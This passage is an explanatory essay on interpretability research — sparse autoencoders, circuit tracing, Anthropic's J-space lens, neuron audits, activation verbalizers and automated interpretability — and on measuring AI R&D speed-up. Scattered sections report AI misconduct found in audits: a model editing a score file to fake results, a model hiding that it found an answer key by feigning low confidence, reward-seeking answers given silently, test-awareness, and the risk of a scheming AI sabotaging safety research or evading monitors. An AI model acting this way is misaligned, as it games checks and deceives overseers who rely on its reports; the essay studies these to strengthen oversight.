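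OpenAI's researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. To measure what the autoencoder lost, they replaced the activations at one layer with its reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Most papers of the time reported much more flattering figures, as Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out. The usual measure compared the loss with the reconstruction, L₁, to the original loss, L, and to the loss when the layer's activity is set to zero, L₀:

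share recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose that a model's loss L is 2, its loss L₁ with an autoencoder's reconstruction in place of one layer is 2.25, and its loss L₀ without that layer is 10. The share recovered is 97%, but a model without one of its layers performs so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. On that estimate, a rise in loss from 2 to 2.25 cancels out a more than tenfold increase in computing power, since 1.125²⁰ is about 10.5. These losses came from replacing a single layer, and tracing a circuit through autoencoder features requires replacing several.

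A larger autoencoder would recover some of what is missing, but probably not all of it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the reconstruction error from the original activations. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did. One possible reason is that autoencoders represent every concept as a direction, while language models arrange some concepts differently. The days of the week, for example, form a circle, which an autoencoder has to approximate with several separate features.

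### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

If features are real parts of a model, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them. They saw the same problem in three language models. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the type that was then state of the art.

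Ecologists have a method that gives an optimistic reading of this result. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of a second catch have marks. If the two autoencoders are two catches from one stock of real features, the size of the stock is about

131,000 × 131,000 / (0.3 × 131,000) ≈ 437,000

The true number would be higher, because common features are easier to find and so appear in both samples more often than chance predicts. On this reading, the autoencoders are incomplete but sound, and researchers could combine several.

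Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Two people can each cut a cake into eight slices and end up with different slices, without either having missed any cake. If they are right, researchers cannot say definitively what share of a model's features they have found, and the increase from 4,096 features to 34 million is a poor measure of how much of a model people understand.

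### The price of one explanation

Circuit tracing is harder than finding features with autoencoders because it has to show how features lead to one another. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas example through a stand-in for the model, built from features, but they succeeded with only about a quarter of their prompts.

The stand-in needs a lot of help from the real model. For each prompt, the researchers copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and hold them fixed. They also add a correction at every layer and token for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original. Once these are fixed, the influence of an active feature s on a later feature t is simply

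influence = fₛ × wₛₜ

where fₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is a fixed weight for the connection. The input to each feature is the sum of such influences plus a constant. These influences are the links in the graph.

Without the corrections, the stand-in is much less accurate. In tests on a smaller research model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The corrections appear in the graph as influences that nobody can interpret. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. That missing explanation is the most interesting part of the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern.

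Anthropic said in March 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, explaining the choice of one token satisfactorily takes 12 hours on average. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Many tokens are too predictable to need an explanation, so this overstates the time needed to understand an answer. Even so, people could not have explained a day's work by an AI agent this way.

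Finding features also takes a lot of computing power. In 2024, DeepMind trained hundreds of autoencoders on small Gemma 2 models and released them as Gemma Scope. This took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a far larger language model.

### When the explanation is an illusion

Some explanations of large models may be false. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found apparent activity in its brain. Such an analysis tests thousands of tiny regions, and if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking active by accident, 8,000 regions will produce about eight false alarms.

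*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, collects similar failures from research on neural networks. Several popular methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. These networks have no learned computation to explain.

An autoencoder can find seemingly meaningful features in a random network because text has structure of its own. If passages about cooking use different words from passages about football, they will usually produce different activations even in an untrained network. An autoencoder can separate the two, and a person who reads the results will see a cooking feature that describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

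The obvious precaution is to run every method on a random network too, and to trust only what the trained network adds. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and named alternatives. The Dallas experiment holds up fairly well by this standard. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", and it is very hard to see how an illusory circuit could have led them to predict that word. Labeling a feature after reading 20 passages does not guard against illusory explanations in this way.

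### Simpler probes did better

Features could still be useful even if they are incomplete and somewhat arbitrary. In work published in March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests from users. The team compared autoencoder features with an ordinary probe trained on labelled examples.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that it had not seen in training. No single feature was nearly as accurate. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse on new kinds, so the reconstruction had lost information that the original probe used. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then moved most of its effort away from autoencoders.

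The comparison suited the probe because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find things nobody thought to look for. But each finding is a hypothesis that researchers must test with further experiments.

### A small workspace inside Claude

Autoencoders are meant to account for all of a layer's activity, and they treat every part of it as equally important. Anthropic research published in July 2026 suggests that a model uses only a small part of this activity for most of its deliberate reasoning. The researchers found this part with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations partway through the network into words.

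*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets out the method. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Here the inputs are the activations h at one token in some layer, and the outputs are the activations in the final layer, at that token or a later one. The researchers calculated such tables across 1,000 texts and averaged them into a single table, J, for each layer. To read an activation, they replace all the remaining layers with J and then apply the model's own readout, W:

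scores = W · norm(J h)

The norm function rescales the numbers as the model normally would. The highest-scoring words are the ones this activation tends to make the model produce at some point. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one sentence.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The sentence contained no arithmetic, but the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In another experiment, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

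The researchers call the space of these word patterns the J-space. About 25 words are meaningfully active in it at a time, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. To test its influence, they split the activity representing a concept, such as a sport Claude was thinking of, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside carried 6 or 7% of the variation. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the new concept became one of Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside had the same effect in 5% of trials.

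*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes an experiment that removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, judged the mood of a text and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it summarized worse than a much smaller model. The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe the human brain uses to share a few thoughts among many specialized systems.

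Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the neuroscientists who developed that theory, find the parallel convincing in many respects. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they note that the 25 words are often different aspects of the same thing, and that later analysis found only about six coherent ideas at once. In the same collection, Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on a model with public weights.

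This changes what counts as explaining enough of a model. A tool that covers less than a tenth of the activity fails by the standard of the 2024 autoencoders. But if a model has to plan a deception step by step, the plan should pass through that tenth, and researchers could read parts of it without explaining the rest of the activity. They have caught some misconduct this way. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

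But the lens can't show everything the model knows. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the J-space. When they asked it only to continue the passage, it used the same knowledge to supply an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared. Similarly, when they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

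Well-practised skills therefore seem to bypass the workspace. Deception would be much harder to read if a model had practised it until it became routine, as writing Spanish is. Reinforcement learning gives AI agents so much practice that developers can't assume bad behaviour will always require deliberate thought.

Researchers also have to interpret the words. "Fake" appeared when Claude realized that a test was staged, when it read tampered-with search results, and when a model trained to sabotage code began to answer an ordinary request. The word alone doesn't show who is faking what. The basic lens can find only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also doesn't show how the model calculates, so researchers could see Claude reach "nine" and then "seven" without learning how it squared three.

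### Are neurons readable after all?

The other major claim of 2026 is that researchers gave up on individual neurons too soon. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure. He now estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, counting each neuron once for positive activity and once for negative. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

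These figures come from preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, and they depend on which responses the auditor counts. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. An auditor who counts only strong responses would say it has one function, while one who includes weak responses might say it has three. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers not to rely too heavily on the number.

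His colleagues at Goodfire, Tigges and others, therefore tested whether weak activity matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This is like training the model with slightly more than half the compute, by the rule of thumb that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction worsened that model's performance far more.

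The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the researchers kept the strong activations exactly as they were instead of rebuilding them from an explanation. The test shows that a small share of the activity accounts for most of the effect, but not whether that share can be understood. To find out, the researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When that model simulated the neuron's strong activity from the description, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

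An accuracy of 95% is less impressive for a neuron that is seldom active. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and that the description is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the others. Of the passages where it predicts strong activity, only

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

would really produce it. Part of the problem may be that people describe what activates a neuron when they should describe what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. These have nothing in common until one learns that the program is called John the Ripper. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", although an earlier AI-written description of it did not mention the name. In the cases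 they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model, and the size of the model turns out to matter. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose in all four families without a router:

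| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Increase in size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

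The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the models did, which is mildly good news for interpretability. But a researcher explaining one token in the largest Gemma 3 model must still consider about twenty times as many active neurons as in the smallest.

Goodfire's test also left alone a group of neurons that its model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai counted those too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. A neuron that receives only computer code will appear to specialize in code, even if it would respond just as strongly to other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a simple statistical method made neurons look almost as specialized as the router did. This result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert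 depends much less on what the token is.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a further objection about the texts used, arguing that the real test of an explanation is how well it works on unfamiliar cases. It suggests trying Goodfire's methods on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. At a minimum, an explanation should let us predict the model's behaviour better than we could by reading the prompt.

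### 90% or 0.01%

Several prominent researchers were skeptical of Cammarata's essay. Nanda thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said that the real difficulties are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The measurements that Goodfire published three weeks later partly address Potts's complaint that the essay was little more than a hunch, but not his point about the remaining difficulties.

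Cammarata's 90% is at least 9,000 times Hilton's figure, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name. A model's behaviour also depends on how neurons interact, and the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token can form about 41 billion pairs. In most pairs, the two neurons hardly affect each other, but accurately labelling all 286,000 neurons doesn't show which pairs are the exceptions.

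Tracing circuits directly through neurons takes less work than it used to. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these circuits can be as small as those built from autoencoder features. Researchers who use them don't have to train an autoencoder, and they avoid its errors. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject, and small groups of neurons carried out the separate steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. These are among the simplest things a language model does. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers makes thousands of choices over many hours, and each may depend on a different set of neurons.

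## Whether AI systems can do the explaining

Automated interpretability uses AI systems to find, describe and test the internal structures of AI systems. People could not trace thousands of choices by hand at 12 hours per token, but AI agents can study many thousands of neurons at once. If automated interpretability works well enough, the progress that adds new structures to models also speeds up their explanation, which is then no longer limited by how fast people work.

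In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects humans to run out of time if AI does the work of making AI more capable while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

How much automation helps depends on how much of the job it covers. Suppose an explanation takes a researcher ten hours, eight to find it and two to check it. If AI cuts the eight hours to a few minutes, the researcher still needs the other two, so output rises only about fivefold. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast,

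speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does a fraction p of the work of explaining structures, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI is. To explain structures a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work, including nearly all of the checking.

### Describing neurons and checking the descriptions

The basic method dates from May 2023, when OpenAI researchers used GPT-4, then the company's best model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. It works in three steps:

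1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the neuron's activity marked at each token, and writes a short description, such as "references to films".
2. In a separate session, GPT-4 sees the description and some new passages, but not the neuron's activity, and guesses how active the neuron is at each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

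A score of 0.7 means the guesses account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity, since 0.7² is 0.49. Only 1.7% of the neurons scored higher than that, even though the test included passages chosen because they activated the neuron being tested. Descriptions by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 was not the only problem. The method worked less well on larger models, but GPT-4 wrote better descriptions than weaker models did, which suggested that the method would improve as AI models improved.

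A high score can also hide a mistake. Suppose a neuron responds only to dog shows, and the description says "dogs". Most random passages don't mention dogs, so the description correctly predicts no activity for them. Only a passage about dogs outside a show would reveal that the description is too broad. AI can help correct such mistakes. The scores went up when the OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

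Transluce, the laboratory that traced the 9.11 mistake to dates and Bible verses, made the method cheaper and better in 2024. For each neuron in Llama 3.1-8B, one model wrote several candidate descriptions, a second model scored them, and the system kept the best. By this automatic score, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Finding the date and verse neurons so quickly required a searchable list of descriptions for the whole model.

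A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together. Arora and colleagues, who showed that circuits can be small when researchers trace them through neurons, have since worked on automating the next step. Their *ADAG* (2026) sorts the parts of a circuit into groups by what influences them and what they influence. One model then describes each group, and another tests the description. Lindsey and colleagues had to group the parts of the Dallas graph by hand.

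### Turning activations into sentences

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary language. The simplest way to train one uses activations whose content researchers already know. For example, they tell a model to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply and record its activations later in the conversation. They then train the verbalizer to answer questions about those activations, with the correct answers derived from the instruction.

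Astral Codex Ten gives an example from Claude Mythos Preview, which accidentally found the answer key to a test while exploring the computer it was running on. According to the verbalizer, the model decided to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". The model then gave the correct answer with low confidence.

This kind of training covers only what researchers can already verify, and the verbalizer's explanations of anything else may be guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change verbalizers' scores by about 10%. When they asked a verbalizer why a model had answered as it did in a test about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up, unrelated story about making a brand name memorable.

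Their natural language autoencoder, in which a second model (the reconstructor) rebuilds the activations from the verbalizer's description, doesn't need known answers. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activations, h, each of fewer than 500 tokens, and gets a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor produces a closer copy, h′:

reward = −|h − h′|²

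At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received activations from the middle of a network as input. The researchers therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. After this stage, the models could reconstruct about 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. The descriptions kept the style of the summaries throughout, so their readability comes largely from the first stage and doesn't show that the model's thoughts are naturally in clear English.

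Two models that have to pass information to each other might develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so it was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think such a code would probably develop if they trained the models hard enough.

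They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description's rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house instead.

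In another experiment, researchers told the model that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the edited version to steer the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so this is good evidence that the description had captured a belief that influenced the answer.

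### How a verbalizer invents things

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a famous set of royal annals that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

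The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions kept improving. This may be partly because a false detail can still be useful. The reconstructor can infer from the name of the wrong Korean book that the text is about Korean history. Deleting false statements related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. The reward therefore allows, and may even encourage, plausible inventions.

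Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record for checking statements about the model's thinking. They have tested rules of thumb, such as trusting themes over details, only on statements about texts, and they hope these rules also apply to statements about the model's thinking.

Researchers can check indirectly whether the method detects when a model suspects it is being tested. The verbalizer found signs of this in only 2 of 50 real programming conversations, both of which were about designing tests. It found signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 actual tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a figure of 26% for one of the 16, a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers made test questions more realistic, the signs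 generally became less common.

This is reasonable evidence that the method tracks real suspicion, but the percentages don't measure how common the suspicion is. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, so they could easily have missed the relevant part.

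The method could also miss something important because it leaves 20 to 40% of the variation unexplained. The J-space, the small part of Claude's activity that most of its deliberate reasoning seems to pass through, accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer. A reconstruction could therefore score well and still leave out much of the reasoning. This probably doesn't happen in every case, since the descriptions do pick up plans and suspicions, but the reconstruction score alone can't rule it out.

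### A readable report is not yet an explanation

A fluent sentence about a model's thoughts is much easier to read than a graph of features, but the reader may not learn how the model works from it. The verbalizer that produces the sentence is also a network that nobody fully understands, and Astral Codex Ten points out that it can't explain what it knows. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which such reports did not help AI agents predict a model's behaviour.

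In an audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. The researchers then traced the computation and found features for "ends with 91" that were active from the original problem onwards. The model attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's answer. The descriptions gave the researchers a hypothesis, and the tracing showed how the model came to give its own answer instead of the tool's.

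A report can also help researchers trace a model's behavior to its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, as if it had decided that the user's first language was Russian. So the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some. A person can understand that cause, and a developer can remove it, without knowing which neurons were involved.

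An *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) from Oxford proposes a practical test for explanations, using the example of a family doctor who receives a prediction from a medical AI. A good explanation describes what happened inside the model in medical terms and lets the doctor notice if something is wrong. It doesn't need to persuade the doctor that the prediction is right. By this standard, a verbalizer that always gives a sensible-sounding account could be worse than none, because it would make mistakes sound sensible too.

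### Does explanation speed up as much as everything else?

Even good automated tools won't close the gap if AI speeds up capability research more than interpretability research. In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published the best evidence so far on how fast capability research is moving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data and concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

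*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI has added about 0.8. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

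Nobody has published a comparable figure for interpretability, but the effect of a doubling is easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which researchers start with 1/32 of the structures mapped and finish in five years. If AI makes new structures arrive twice as fast, the total quadruples each year instead of doubling.

| Yearly growth in mapped structures | Yearly growth in all structures | Result |
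|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | Complete after 5 years |
| 4 times | 4 times | Stuck at 1/32 |
| 16 times | 4 times | Complete after 2.5 years |

If AI speeds up only capability research, interpretability researchers never catch up. If it doubles the speed of both fields, they catch up in half the time, because they were already gaining. But if the total number of structures was already growing faster than the number mapped, equal help would widen the gap faster. AI assistance therefore favours interpretability only if it helps that field more than capability research, or if the field was already catching up. Some of what AI discovers about models would also help developers make them more capable, as Soares warned.

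OpenAI's figures show that the benefit varies widely between tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models. We therefore can't infer much about interpretability from an average speed-up for AI research.

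Carlsmith offers a better way to predict which research AI will speed up most, by asking how easily people can evaluate the results. What he calls number-go-up tasks have a score to improve, such as accuracy on a benchmark. Empirical research is harder to evaluate, but experiments can show whether a hypothesis is wrong, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. In conceptual research, people can often do little more than think about an argument, and experts disagree about which arguments are good. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check.

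Much capability research consists of raising scores. Interpretability has scores too, such as the accuracy of a neuron description or a reconstruction, and AI agents could work on them continuously. But DeepMind's team improved its autoencoders' reconstructions in 2024 and couldn't say what the improvement was good for. The natural language autoencoder's reconstructions also improved, but its false statements didn't become less frequent. An AI that worked much faster on the same scores could raise them a lot without making the explanations more useful or truthful.

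Most interpretability research is empirical, however, which makes it a better candidate for automation than much other safety research. If someone says that certain features stand for Texas, anyone with access to the model can replace them and see whether the model's answer changes. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues from this advantage that AI is likely to make safety-relevant progress in interpretability, though perhaps only on problems with well-specified objectives. Deciding whether a description of a deceptive model leaves out anything important does not have a well-specified objective.

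Interpretability might gain more from AI agents than capability research does in one respect. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools rose by about 900% after July, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off, possibly because capability experiments need scarce computing power however fast agents write the code. Many interpretability experiments require only a few runs of a finished model, so agents could do far more of them with the same hardware. This advantage is plausible but not certain, because some interpretability work, such as training large autoencoders, also takes a great deal of computing power.

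OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) notes that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, but that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If judging results takes a fifth of the time in interpretability research, automating the rest can make that research at most five times as fast.

### Trusting an AI's account of AI

To remove that limit, AI would have to check explanations as well as write them. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety research organization FAR.AI, presents a system that checks whether a study followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But agents sometimes reported ablations (experiments that disable part of a network) that did not match what was in the code. The speaker concludes that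 automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is partly automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

Carlsmith distinguishes judging research by its content from judging it by how it was produced. People usually do both. A scientist who can't check every step of a colleague's work may still have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. People have less evidence of this kind about an AI, which might write whatever earns a good rating. An AI that was scheming, meaning secretly pursuing power, might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly.

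This is especially awkward for verbalizers, because the easiest way to make one is to start from a copy of the model it will examine. Astral Codex Ten notes the obvious flaw in asking a copy of a model whether the model is plotting something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. They reward their verbalizer for helping to rebuild the activations, so it may report a deceptive thought even if the original model would hide it, since omitting the thought would make the reconstruction worse. But if the thought accounts for only a small part of the activity, omitting it barely affects the reconstruction. Dubach warns that developers could also ruin the method by rewarding models for activations that look harmless.

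One proposal is to have a weaker model interpret a stronger one. The weaker model would be less capable of complicated deception, and people would have had more time to study it. It could help them understand a slightly stronger model, which could then help with the next. Much of the work also requires patience more than intelligence. For example, describing the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token mostly means reading a huge number of passages.

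Weaker models already do some of the checking. To count false statements in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, compare each statement with the text. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes. Its task was fairly easy, however, because it was reading ordinary prose about a text it could see.

A model's activations may be harder for a different model to read. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models generally learned to explain their own internals better than other models could, even when the other models were considerably more capable. Developers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate interpreter that shares the flaws of the model it explains and a less accurate one that they have more reason to trust.

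A weaker model might also lack the concepts it needs. The AlphaZero study gives some reason for hope, because earlier versions of the network could learn some of its later concepts from a few examples. But the researchers discarded nearly all the candidate concepts because the earlier versions could not learn them this way, and nobody knows how many of the discarded concepts were real. A long chain of interpreters also has many points where errors can occur. If each step has a 95% chance of producing a reliable interpreter, the chance that all ten steps in a chain succeed is only about 60%.

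People need to trust an AI interpreter less if they make it predict the results of experiments. Suppose an untrusted AI had predicted that replacing the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the California ones would produce the answer "Sacramento". A person or a much weaker model could have run the test and read the answer, whatever the AI's motives. Such tests can expose a false claim about a structure, but they can't reveal a structure the AI chose not to mention.

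## How to measure which is growing faster

METR used scores for what each model can do to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Interpretability researchers have no agreed score for how well people understand a model, so anyone who says that understanding is falling behind or catching up is comparing measured capabilities with their own impression of how well models are understood.

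### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of capability is a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, going by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. People and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and METR fits a curve to the models' successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes an expert and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has roughly the form

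chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For a task that takes exactly h, the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of less than seven hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

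The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. There are also few very long tasks to measure with, even after METR (2026) increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January.

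Even if time horizons were measured exactly, a steady doubling time would not prove that models are gaining ability at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

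The trend may also be slower in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI doing their own research. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that several other measures of capability have clearly accelerated, but warns that this acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

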